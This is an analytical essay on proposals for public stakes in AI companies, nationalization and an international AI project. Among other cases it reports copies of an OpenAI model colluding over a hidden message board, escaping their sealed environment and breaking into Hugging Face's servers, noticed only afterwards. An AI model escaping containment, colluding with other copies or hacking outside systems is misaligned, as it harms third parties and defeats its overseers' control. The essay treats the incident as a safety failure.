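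Trump took up the idea in June, saying that a government stake could become "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Industry supporters were discussing a stake of 1 to 5 percent. Trump wants the companies to agree voluntarily, while Sanders would compel them, but Trump said the two have "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Trump's officials disagreed about the form the stake should take. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. David Sacks, who had recently left as Trump's AI adviser, opposed the idea and warned of a "corporate-government fusion".

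The administration did something similar in August 2025, when it took 9.9 percent of Intel, the American chipmaker. Morin (2026), in a newsletter, explains that it converted unpaid government grants and a defence award into about $8.9 billion of shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. Other chip stocks had also done well, so the government's stake may have had little to do with the rise.

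The government's stake in Intel is a better precedent for making money from a company than for controlling one, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government could also trade grants for the stake, since Intel was waiting for money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. OpenAI has no such grants, and Axios reports that a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress.

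### What has happened since July

Neither plan has made visible progress. No AI lab appears to have given the government any shares. OpenAI's valuation has risen to $1.25 trillion, so a 5 percent gift would now cost its owners about $62 billion. The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

Private gifts to children's accounts have moved faster. In November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Bessent announced that one of the company's seven founders planned a large donation to Trump Accounts. *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he did not give the founder's name or the amount. News followed ten days later that SpaceX and Elon Musk will give two SpaceX shares to every active account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). The government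 already puts $1,000 into the accounts of children born from 2025 to 2028.

These gifts are close to what Bessent wanted. They give some families a direct stake in AI companies without making the government a shareholder. But adults get nothing, and a child with two shares has no say in what SpaceX does. The donors also decide whether to give anything.

### The government as owner and regulator

The most common objection to public shareholding is that it would weaken regulation. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot stay neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them. Leddy quotes this argument in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, a report for tax professionals. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who support publicly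 built models, also fear that a state that profits from AI would regulate it leniently, citing Norway's oil holdings.

Norway is a mixed example. The state owns two-thirds of the country's main oil company and keeps opening new fields, but it also taxes carbon emissions heavily and has done more than almost any other country to promote electric cars. Its sovereign wealth fund, however, invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company, so Norway's regulators rarely have to discipline a company the fund owns shares in. The American fund would hold a 50 percent stake in the companies that American regulators most need to watch.

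OpenAI's offer made the conflict look especially bad because, as Axios noted, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Morin argues that ethics rules in other regulated industries exist to prevent this kind of transfer from a company to its regulator. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) observed that a small gift beforehand costs relatively little. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

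A reasonable reply is that the government already profits from the companies it regulates. The 21 percent federal tax on company profits is worth about as much to the Treasury as a 21 percent nonvoting stake. The federal government also taxes tobacco and still restricts it. On this view, a 5 percent stake adds little to the conflict. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public would lose about $4 billion on its stake, which is very small compared with annual federal spending of around $7 trillion.

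The reply doesn't work for a 50 percent stake. If the Sanders fund lost a tenth of its value, that would be a loss of $700 billion, and everyone's yearly payment would drop by about $100. A regulator who held back a dangerous model could expect angry calls from members of Congress. Separating the commission from the regulators would help a little, but the president would appoint the leaders of both.

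In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defend public stakes and argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of such deals. For AI, the most valuable of these would probably be information. A regulator often learns about a problem when a company reports it, while a director can ask to see safety tests and spending plans before the company acts. If the commission passed on what its directors learned, within the limits of confidentiality, public ownership could make regulators better informed but also more reluctant to regulate. A law requiring companies to show inspectors the same documents would inform regulators without adding to that reluctance.

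### Does the public already own AI?

DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska. Those governments invested money from resources they already owned or controlled, while the American government has no such claim to the shares of AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) makes a similar criticism and compares the idea to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because the public wrote the text it was trained on. This is a good argument that AI companies owe somebody something, but not that they owe it to Americans in equal shares. The people who wrote that text live all over the world, and many of them still own the copyright. If the companies stole their work, as stated in the bill's findings, an Indian novelist has a better claim than an American who never wrote anything. Sanders would do better to rely on the ordinary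 power to tax, which doesn't depend on who created the thing being taxed.

That power has limits, and companies would certainly challenge the transfer in court. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. The bill presents the transfer as a tax, and courts have let Congress impose very high taxes. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that a federal programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking. A demand for half of a company, including voting rights, looks more like that programme than like an income tax. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax on property among the states by population, which is probably why the bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity.

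The bill's defenders could answer that shareholders would keep their existing shares and the company would only issue new ones. That may not persuade a court, since shareholders would still lose half of their ownership. A safer design would be a tax in dollars that companies could choose to pay in shares, which would look much more like an ordinary tax. But companies with plenty of cash would pay in cash, and the public would get fewer votes.

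Companies might also try to leave the United States, though the bill makes this difficult for existing ones. If a foreign company bought an American lab, US tax law would generally still treat the combined company as American if the lab's old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. Companies with substantial business in their new home country are exempt, so a lab would have to move much of its work abroad to escape. New founders could avoid the problem more easily by setting up in London or Toronto, and experienced staff could leave American labs to join them. Over a decade, this is probably a bigger risk than OpenAI or Anthropic leaving.

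### Taxes instead of shares

Some critics think the government should tax AI companies instead of taking a stake in them. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." Suggestions include taking a share of companies' pre-tax income and taxing every token a model processes. Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, partly to slow automation down.

A profits tax would raise little from the labs now, because a company with no profit owes nothing. Shares would let the public benefit from a company's growth years before it made a profit. A tax on tokens or sales would raise cash immediately, but the labs don't yet have enough revenue to pay for anything like Sanders's dividend. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. Even if the government took all of it, each American would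 get only about $315 a year. Any plan that promises $1,000 depends heavily on chipmakers and the largest technology companies.

Taxes also interfere less with regulation than public shareholding does. Officials who collect a tax don't have to watch the share price or sit on the board, and Congress can change the rate if AI turns out to be more or less profitable than expected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that taxes on relevant companies could finance a universal basic income. Taxation is the simpler policy for people who mainly want to distribute the money widely, but it would not satisfy Sanders, who also wants the public to have a vote on what the companies build.

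### Could the public slow AI down?

When he introduced the bill, Sanders said the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". If the commission decided that a planned model was too dangerous to train, it could not ordinarily put the matter to a shareholder vote. Its directors would have to block the budget for the training run or replace the managers. A determined commission could do this at a company with a simple share structure, but it might need the trust's agreement at Anthropic, and it might have no directors at OpenAI.

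If the commission got one company to wait, the others would carry on. This is the race that longtermists worry about, and an owner of half of every American lab would be well placed to stop it. The commission could tell all of them to wait three months, and none would lose ground to another. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct, and the labs compete on release dates and the size of training runs.

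The ban is sensible because a common owner of rival companies could otherwise raise everyone's prices. The commission might try to get around it by asking every board to adopt the same general rule, such as no release before outside testers have finished, and arguing that the rule concerns safety rather than competition. A shareholder could challenge that in court. If Sanders wants the fund to have the power to slow AI down, he should add an exception for safety measures that the commission publishes and applies equally to every company, though the fund would still have no votes in Chinese labs.

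The commission would also have to want a slowdown. Its duties include financial solvency, and a slowdown that lowered share prices would reduce payments to the public. Members chosen by congressional leaders who see AI as a race against China would probably vote to speed up development.

The bill would probably slow AI anyway, by discouraging investment. OpenAI needs outside money to cover its losses. If it had raised November's $11 billion by selling new shares under the bill, its existing private owners would have lost $5.5 billion to the fund. Some investors would stay away, and the companies would train fewer or smaller models. Splitting up Google, Microsoft and Amazon in 90 days would delay them further. But this slowdown would most affect whichever company most needed new capital, whether or not its models were dangerous. A lab short of money might also cut safety research first.

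## Turning AI companies into public agencies: the left case for nationalization

Senator Sanders's bill would keep the AI companies as businesses, with the public as their largest shareholder. Some writers on the left would rather not run them as businesses at all. The most concrete plan comes from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, the researcher who wants a federal agency to build public models. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that if investors give up on the two companies, the federal government should take them over and run them as public agencies. The essay appeared in the summer of 2026, when Nvidia's shares were slumping and SpaceX's had dropped soon after its stock market listing.

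In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the same two writers had already rejected the senator's idea of a public shareholding. They agree with him that the most urgent risk from AI is the concentration of power, wealth and control, but they think share ownership would tie the public interest to company profits. A public agency would avoid that problem because it has no share price.

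### A laboratory and a utility

Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research arm would work like a national laboratory, with money and oversight from Congress. The computing arm, which runs the models for customers, would work like a public water or electricity utility. Local or regional bodies would own it, it would serve the whole country, and regulators would balance its prices against its investment needs.

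The models would carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data. The laboratories would cooperate, so they would no longer need to spend enormous sums training rival models. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would move to civil-service pay.

Some of these parts don't fit together well. The contractors who run many national laboratories can pay more than the civil service, and an AI laboratory would probably need the same freedom.

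The computing arm is harder to set up for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a government that took them over would inherit few data centres, along with contracts that Parekh puts at about $750 billion and $895 billion respectively. A bankrupt company can usually get out of contracts it no longer wants, so the agency might keep only the ones it needed. But Microsoft, Amazon and the other providers would still own the buildings and chips. A real public utility would have to buy those too, or build its own.

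The agencies would also need a lot of money. At their third-quarter pace, the two companies together lose about $46 billion a year, excluding OpenAI's share awards to staff. Schneier and Sanders put federal research spending at about $200 billion a year, so covering the loss would take almost a quarter of it. Lower pay and fewer duplicate training runs would save some money, but licensed data costs more. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be "open". If that includes publishing the weights, any cloud company could sell the same models without paying for the research, and the agencies would lose customers. Taxpayers would then have to fund the agencies permanently, as they do particle physics.

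### Have the markets rejected them?

The plan depends on the companies failing, and Schneier and Sanders give several reasons to expect that they will. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and is out of date within months, which leaves little time to earn the money back. The best models are similar, so no company can charge a high price, and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Business customers are also learning to use fewer tokens.

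Four months later, these arguments look weak for Anthropic. Its shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, 34 percent above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although they fell to about $95 by the afternoon. Clark Randall, in Jacobin's *Anthropic’s IPO Is a Bid to Manufacture Confidence* (2026), treats the listing as an attempt to shore up belief in the company while most Americans are turning against data centres. That may be part of the motive, but investors still put in more than $100 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only about 3 percent of its revenue. Customers paid $17 billion in three months for its products when they could have downloaded a Chinese model for free, so they evidently don't see the two as interchangeable.

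OpenAI is in more trouble. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Counting share awards, its operating loss last quarter was about $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue. It is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, which would cover only six months of next year's expected burn. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, so borrowing is expensive. But OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion next year, and if it gets anywhere near that, it will probably find the money it needs.

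Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list its shares at less than its current $1.25 trillion valuation. That would be embarrassing but far from a collapse. Even after a 90 percent fall, the company would be worth $125 billion, and Microsoft or another large firm would probably want to buy it. A reader commenting on the essay on Schneier's blog similarly argued that if the companies fail, someone will buy what is left. The government would then have to outbid a large technology company or block the sale on competition grounds.

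The most likely scenario is therefore that OpenAI fails and Anthropic and Google don't. The United States would then own one weakened laboratory with two strong private competitors, which is closer to a public option than to a nationalized industry.

### Is AGI a fanciful goal?

Schneier and Sanders want the public laboratories to make AI as useful as possible to society and to drop what they call the "fanciful and anti-social goal" of replacing people with AGI. They point out that the promise of AGI is the companies' main pitch to investors, which is a good reason to distrust that promise.

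But "fanciful" is no longer the right word. AI doesn't yet match people at most intellectual work, but it completes software projects that would take a skilled person a day and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. More than a thousand AI workers have asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Some of them own shares that benefit from the hype, but they probably wouldn't ask for a slowdown if they only wanted to raise the share price.

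The plan could work without this premise, but it would need a stricter mandate. A laboratory trying to make AI more useful will work on reasoning, long tasks and independence from supervision, as a company pursuing AGI does, so it could reach AGI without aiming for it. Schneier and Sanders suggest limiting the computing power used for training according to its cost and public benefit. They propose this to save money and energy, but a legal cap on training runs would also slow the development of dangerous capabilities. The cap would be the most valuable part of their plan for anyone worried about catastrophe.

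### The claim that everyone made it

Most of the left's case for nationalization doesn't depend on a crash. Its most popular argument is that AI companies built their products from other people's work. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that the public built AI and should own it. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* takes the idea furthest. It argues that a chatbot is a "collectivity" like a language, and that no individual can ethically own it because everyone produces it.

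This argument assumes that most of AI's value comes from the shared text, and that people who produce something together should own it together. The Apertus project is evidence against the first assumption. Its team trained on much the same web as other developers, under stricter rules, and got a far weaker model. The text was necessary, but the difference between Apertus and Claude comes mostly from chips, staff and secret methods, which private investors paid for.

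The second premise would apply to far more than AI. Every textbook and every new drug draws on knowledge from earlier generations, and few people want to nationalize textbooks. A defender can reply that no textbook copied almost everything ever written or threatened to put its sources out of work. In Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), Ben Burgis makes the related point that executives who predict their products will ruin millions of livelihoods can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair. This is a good reply, but it mainly supports compensating the people who lose out, and a tax could pay for that.

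Cecilia Rikap, another contributor to the debate in Jacobin, calls American nationalization a "nationalist trap" that would wrong people in other countries whose data went into the models. She wants international democratic control instead. Anyone who takes the common-knowledge argument seriously should probably agree with her.

### Profit and safety

A second argument is that companies pursuing profit will cut corners on safety. One Thousand Means, a newsletter on AI governance from the left, makes this case in a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Its main evidence is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. OpenAI had given several copies of a model a cybersecurity task without an answer. The copies set up a message board inside OpenAI's code, where they helped each other look for ways out of the sealed environment meant to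 keep them offline. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the solution, got out, and broke into its servers to find it. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face contacted it.

The newsletter blames negligence, since nobody was monitoring the models' written reasoning, which is one of the cheaper precautions. It also predicts that OpenAI will release models that have learned from such behaviour, because retraining from an earlier version would cost too much. That prediction is a guess, but OpenAI does have a financial incentive to avoid retraining.

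The same evidence also supports regulation, a less drastic remedy. According to the essay, OpenAI seems unlikely to face any legal penalty, and neither of the main state and federal bills it discusses requires companies to monitor models they haven't released. Legislators could close both gaps without taking ownership of the companies. Peter Dorman anticipates this argument in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026). He thinks outside regulators can restrict how people use AI but will never keep up with how companies train it, while an owner could demand the relevant information in real time.

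A resident inspector could demand it too. One Thousand Means proposes soft nationalization as a first step, with officials who work inside the labs and can stop dangerous activity. The argument for going further, to full ownership, assumes that trillion-dollar companies would eventually capture their inspectors or have the rules repealed. This is quite plausible, but it is a claim about politics and needs separate evidence. It also matters how much of the pressure comes from profit and how much from competition, because a public laboratory ordered to stay ahead of China would have its own reasons to skip a test.

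### Too dangerous for private hands

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to be privately owned, and calls it a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

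Ackerman isn't sure he believes such warnings. He writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud to inflate their share prices. He would nationalize the companies without compensation in either case, so he doesn't have to decide which is true.

One of his charges is unfair. He writes that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because a draft bill the company supports would let regulators block a release only above that number of casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. These thresholds mark where special powers begin, and companies would presumably still be liable for smaller disasters under ordinary law.

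The best reply to Ackerman comes from further left. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) argues that the American state exists to protect the wealth and power of the ruling class, and that giving the state half of the AI industry would tie these companies more closely to war and surveillance. The site is criticizing Senator Sanders's fund, but its objection is stronger against Ackerman, who would give the state all of the industry. Ackerman himself is alarmed at how deeply the industry is embedding itself in the security agencies.

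One Thousand Means answers the objection that nationalization would let Trump control AI with "he already does". The military and immigration authorities already use these companies' products, and the White House can already interfere with releases. This is partly right, but it understates what nationalization would change. A private company can refuse a government contract or sue the government, while the head of a federal agency who refused an order could be fired the same day. The essay notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. Its author thinks a national AI laboratory might first require adding justices to the court, which is a very demanding condition for a plan he or she hopes to have ready by 2028.

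### AI as a public good

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 from a more mainstream position. They start from the idea that AI may be a public good. In Khanna's summary, they compare AI to nuclear technology, which can power a city or destroy one, and argue that governments should treat parts of the industry as they treat nuclear weapons and central banks.

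Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be kept from using it, as with national defence. Markets supply too little of such goods because people benefit whether or not they pay. AI models meet this definition only in part. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running a model occupies expensive chips, and a company can easily shut out customers who don't pay. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a much better example, since it would benefit everyone on earth. The public-good argument therefore supports publicly funded safety research more strongly than it supports a publicly owned ChatGPT.

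The nuclear comparison doesn't settle who should own AI either. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences. A government could likewise own only military AI systems and license private companies to run the rest.

An AI agency could instead be modeled on a central bank. Many governments own their central bank but keep ministers from running it, because politicians facing an election might print money. An agency like this would have a narrow mandate and leaders with long, protected terms, so that no president could rush out an AI model before an election. It would be safer from political abuse than the laboratory Schneier and Sanders propose, but also less democratic.

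### State ownership and socialization

Many socialists want to socialize AI companies by putting workers, users or other affected people in charge, and consider state ownership the wrong goal. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) criticizes the left for treating democracy as a question of who holds the stock. It proposes giving people decision-making power in proportion to how deeply AI affects them, which puts workers who may lose their jobs ahead of engineers, shareholders and elected officials. Nuno Teles, in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), also wants to combine worker power with public control, and expects employers to use AI to lower skills and pay unless workers fight over how employers introduce it.

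If the staff of a frontier lab owned it, a few thousand rich engineers would control the technology. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision within days. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so their interests differed from those of translators and call-centre workers who might lose their jobs to the product.

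Workers elsewhere have a better claim but less leverage. Paolo Natali observes in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that as AI displaces workers, organizing labour will become both harder and more necessary. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer still needs the strikers. Unions might therefore do better to win a legal right to board seats now, while employers still need their members' work.

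One of the two more developed models is the AI cooperative. Trebor Scholz and Stefano Tortorici, whose report the Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes, favor it because they think the fight over AI has to move beyond ethical guidelines to ownership and governance. A cooperative could adapt an open model for its members, as Swiss organizations have done with Apertus, but it is hard to see how one could raise $70 billion a year to compete at the frontier.

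Dorman prefers purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated aim, such as medical research or privacy, rather than for named people as ordinary trusts do. Several trusts with different aims could own different AI companies, so no single government would decide what AI is for. Dorman thinks this is more realistic than expecting a bureaucracy to carry out a democratic mandate faithfully.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust too, though it doesn't own the company. It may have made Anthropic more careful, but Anthropic is still racing its competitors. A trust that owned the whole company would face less pressure from shareholders, but it would still have to find the money for the next model.

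Dorman's pluralism would also worry longtermists. Ten trusts with ten purposes would mean ten laboratories, none of which could make the others stop. A single state owner could stop them all, but it could also misuse them. Socialists who fear the state are therefore likely to disagree with longtermists who fear a race about whether ownership should be divided.

A third group of socialists wants neither kind of ownership. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that companies build AI to make workers' knowledge less valuable, and that a change of owner would not alter this. It calls for a socialist movement against AI. The argument goes too far, because a public owner could choose not to sell the products that harm workers most. But an agency that has to cover its costs would find those products hard to give up, since many business customers buy them to replace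 staff.

### A coalition with people who fear extinction

One Thousand Means wrote its essay to persuade left-wing organizers, then posted it on LessWrong because its author thinks AI safety advocates underrate the organized left as a partner. The author asks left-wing readers to accept that AI has dangerous capabilities, even if they doubt it could cause extinction, and asks safety advocates what would make a coalition with the left succeed or fail.

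The essay plausibly explains why the left has said so little about dangerous AI. In 2021, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics described large language models as "stochastic parrots", which imitate text without understanding the world. These critics also raised concerns about energy use and bias that the left shares. Many people accepted all of these arguments and came to see any talk of powerful AI as advertising for the companies. Schneier and Sanders's remark about AGI belongs to this tradition.

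Others had tried to connect the two camps before. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a 2024 essay for Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms are both up against companies racing for profit. Senator Sanders now makes both camps' arguments. His *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues for sharing wealth and also describes a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with catastrophic results. He has also written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause development.

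One Thousand Means praises the senator but argues that his fund would work against a pause, because social programmes would come to depend on AI profits. It prioritises control of the technology over the money, and would accept a public monopoly on frontier AI if supervision of private labs proved too weak. The laboratory's charter could still include left-wing priorities such as a living wage for the people who label training data, payment for copyrighted work, and clean power from towns that have agreed to host a data centre.

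The coalition would have trouble agreeing on openness. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to be open and transparent. Ackerman calls the same technology a weapon of mass destruction, and the designs of such weapons are classified. A workable compromise would be to publish the laboratory's budget, data sources and test results but keep the weights of its most capable models secret. Many on the left would see this as a military project that uses disclosure for public relations.

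The essay cites a Verasight poll in which 69 percent of Americans supported taking half of AI companies' stock for the public. The poll doesn't support the essay's conclusion that a supermajority backs nationalization, because people who like the idea of a shareholding and a dividend may not want federal officials to run ChatGPT. Lawmakers who campaigned against data centres will take control of Congress early next year, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, but voters who oppose a data centre nearby may also oppose public ownership of one.

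Some executives have considered nationalization too. Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Fortune reported that Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned his peers in June that the momentum was with people who want to nationalize the labs.

### Democratic control is not alignment

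The hardest problem for this coalition is that a democratically governed AI could still be misaligned, because democratic control determines who gives the instructions, not whether the system follows them. Schneier and Sanders write that public models could be "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits", as if developers only had to choose the right values. Nobody can yet reliably make a model adopt the values its developers choose.

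The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates this. Neither OpenAI's shareholders nor its managers wanted its models to attack another company. The company gave the models a task, and they pursued it in a way nobody had intended. If a public agency with a nationally elected board had used the same training and set the same task, its models would probably have done the same thing. Even if voters forbid hacking, developers still have to train models to follow that rule in situations the developers didn't foresee.

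Ownership can affect alignment indirectly. A public laboratory could spend more on monitoring, wait for better methods, or abandon a badly behaved model even after spending a billion dollars on it. One Thousand Means distinguishes two causes of misalignment, a political failure to stop the race and a purely technical failure. The author finds the political question more pressing but admits that a democratically governed AI would still be quite bad if it were technically misaligned.

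How much nationalization would help depends on whether the main obstacle to safe AI is commercial pressure or a lack of knowledge. If researchers already know roughly how to build safe systems and companies are too rushed to do it, a patient public owner could solve most of the problem. If nobody knows how, moving more slowly would help only if the laboratory used the extra time for alignment research and was willing to stop if that research failed. Public ownership doesn't guarantee either. A government that had promised voters cheaper health care from AI, for example, might be as reluctant to stop as private shareholders would be.

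Democratic control would still be necessary even if alignment were solved. A perfectly obedient AI would carry out the wishes of whoever ran the agency, including a president who wanted to stay in office illegally. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse such orders, and a government that no longer needed them would lose a check on its power. A public laboratory would therefore need technical staff who can show that the model follows its instructions, and courts or legislators who can limit those instructions. The left's plans offer much more on how to limit the instructions than on how to show that the model follows them.

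### What to pay the owners

Ackerman thinks the owners of nationalized AI companies should get no compensation. Some readers took his column for a bailout proposal, and one told him about the huge sums France paid for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) admits he hadn't known about those payments but doesn't change his mind. The French government had planned to pay less, but the Constitutional Council ruled in 1982 that the compensation was inadequate.

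American courts would be at least as strict. A law professor argues in a blog post on Reason (2026) that even Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' stock would be an unconstitutional taking. Taking all of it would be more clearly unconstitutional, because nobody could describe it as a tax. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their latest valuations would cost about $2.65 trillion, nearly 40 percent of annual federal spending.

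Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' for national security. He had made the same suggestion in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, after the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. His reasoning is that if the industry is vital to national security, the government can take it. But the law's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without permission from Congress. Congress would have to pass a new law, and the government would still have to pay for the companies it took.

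Schneier and Sanders avoid most of this expense by waiting for a company to go bankrupt. In a bankruptcy, shareholders usually get nothing and creditors share what is left, so the government would have to pay only the creditors, or outbid other buyers. But the plan could also help cause the bankruptcy, because investors who believed the government intended to buy failing labs cheaply would lend less and charge higher interest.

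Guastella's version may be the most realistic. By his figures, AI stocks make up about a third of the stock market, so a crash would put the government under great pressure to rescue the industry. He argues that any bailout should come with public ownership, to avoid repeating the mistakes of 2008. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposes a rescue. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that one has already begun, through tax credits, direct investments and sales deals. If the public is going to pay anyway, it should get something for the money.

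When the United States government rescued General Motors in 2009, it took about 61 percent of the company, and it had sold its entire stake by the end of 2013. Officials saw the stake as an emergency measure and were glad to sell it. A government that rescued OpenAI would probably do the same unless Congress had written a permanent public purpose into the law. Congress could agree on that purpose much more easily before a crash than during one.

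### Staff and rivals who carry on

A buyer of an AI company gets its weights and contracts, but the staff can leave. Schneier and Sanders accept this, writing that researchers who dislike civil-service pay can go elsewhere if any private lab can still afford them. Few labs might be able to after a general crash, but Google funds its AI research largely from search advertising profits and would probably survive a crash that ruined OpenAI. It could hire the best people within weeks, as Microsoft nearly did with OpenAI's staff in 2023. The public would then own a model that, by Schneier and Sanders's account, loses its value within months, and would have lost many of the people who knew how to build the next one.

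A government could reduce staff losses by using contractors or by offering large bonuses to people who stay for several years. It might also attract researchers, such as Coxon, who are frightened of what their employers are doing. These researchers would be especially useful for safety work, but there may not be enough of them to run a frontier laboratory.

Taking over every American lab would leave staff with fewer alternative employers, but Google DeepMind is part of a profitable company, so the government couldn't wait for it to go bankrupt. Congress would have to buy it at full price or ban private frontier development. Schneier and Sanders propose neither, so their plan does little to end the race they criticize.

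The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that even half-ownership would hand China the lead. Adam Thierer, also of R Street, expects full nationalization to bring review procedures, licensing, political favouritism and eventually a regulated monopoly. He notes that some of today's leading AI companies were almost unknown a few years ago, and a state monopoly would leave no room for the next one. People who want fewer new frontier labs would see that as an advantage.

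If the United States nationalized its AI labs and they slowed down by a year, Chinese developers could plausibly take the lead. One Thousand Means argues that some form of nationalization is necessary before Washington can credibly negotiate a slowdown with Beijing, because a government can't promise to restrain companies it doesn't control. "Necessary" is too strong, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into privately owned chemical plants, and the Montreal Protocol restricted ozone-depleting products made by private companies. Public ownership would still help, because the state could stop its labs faster and show inspectors more. But if the United States nationalized the labs before it had an agreement, it would have to either accept falling behind or order its new public lab to race.

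## One international project to build advanced AI

A government that nationalized every AI lab in its own country would still have foreign rivals. The most ambitious proposals therefore call for a single project shared by many countries, usually with a ban on advanced AI development outside it. Their supporters mostly worry about catastrophe, and they think developers are less careful when they have more competitors.

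### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. That AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

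If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Among n evenly matched teams that happens 1/n of the time, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), where the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, they stay at full safety.

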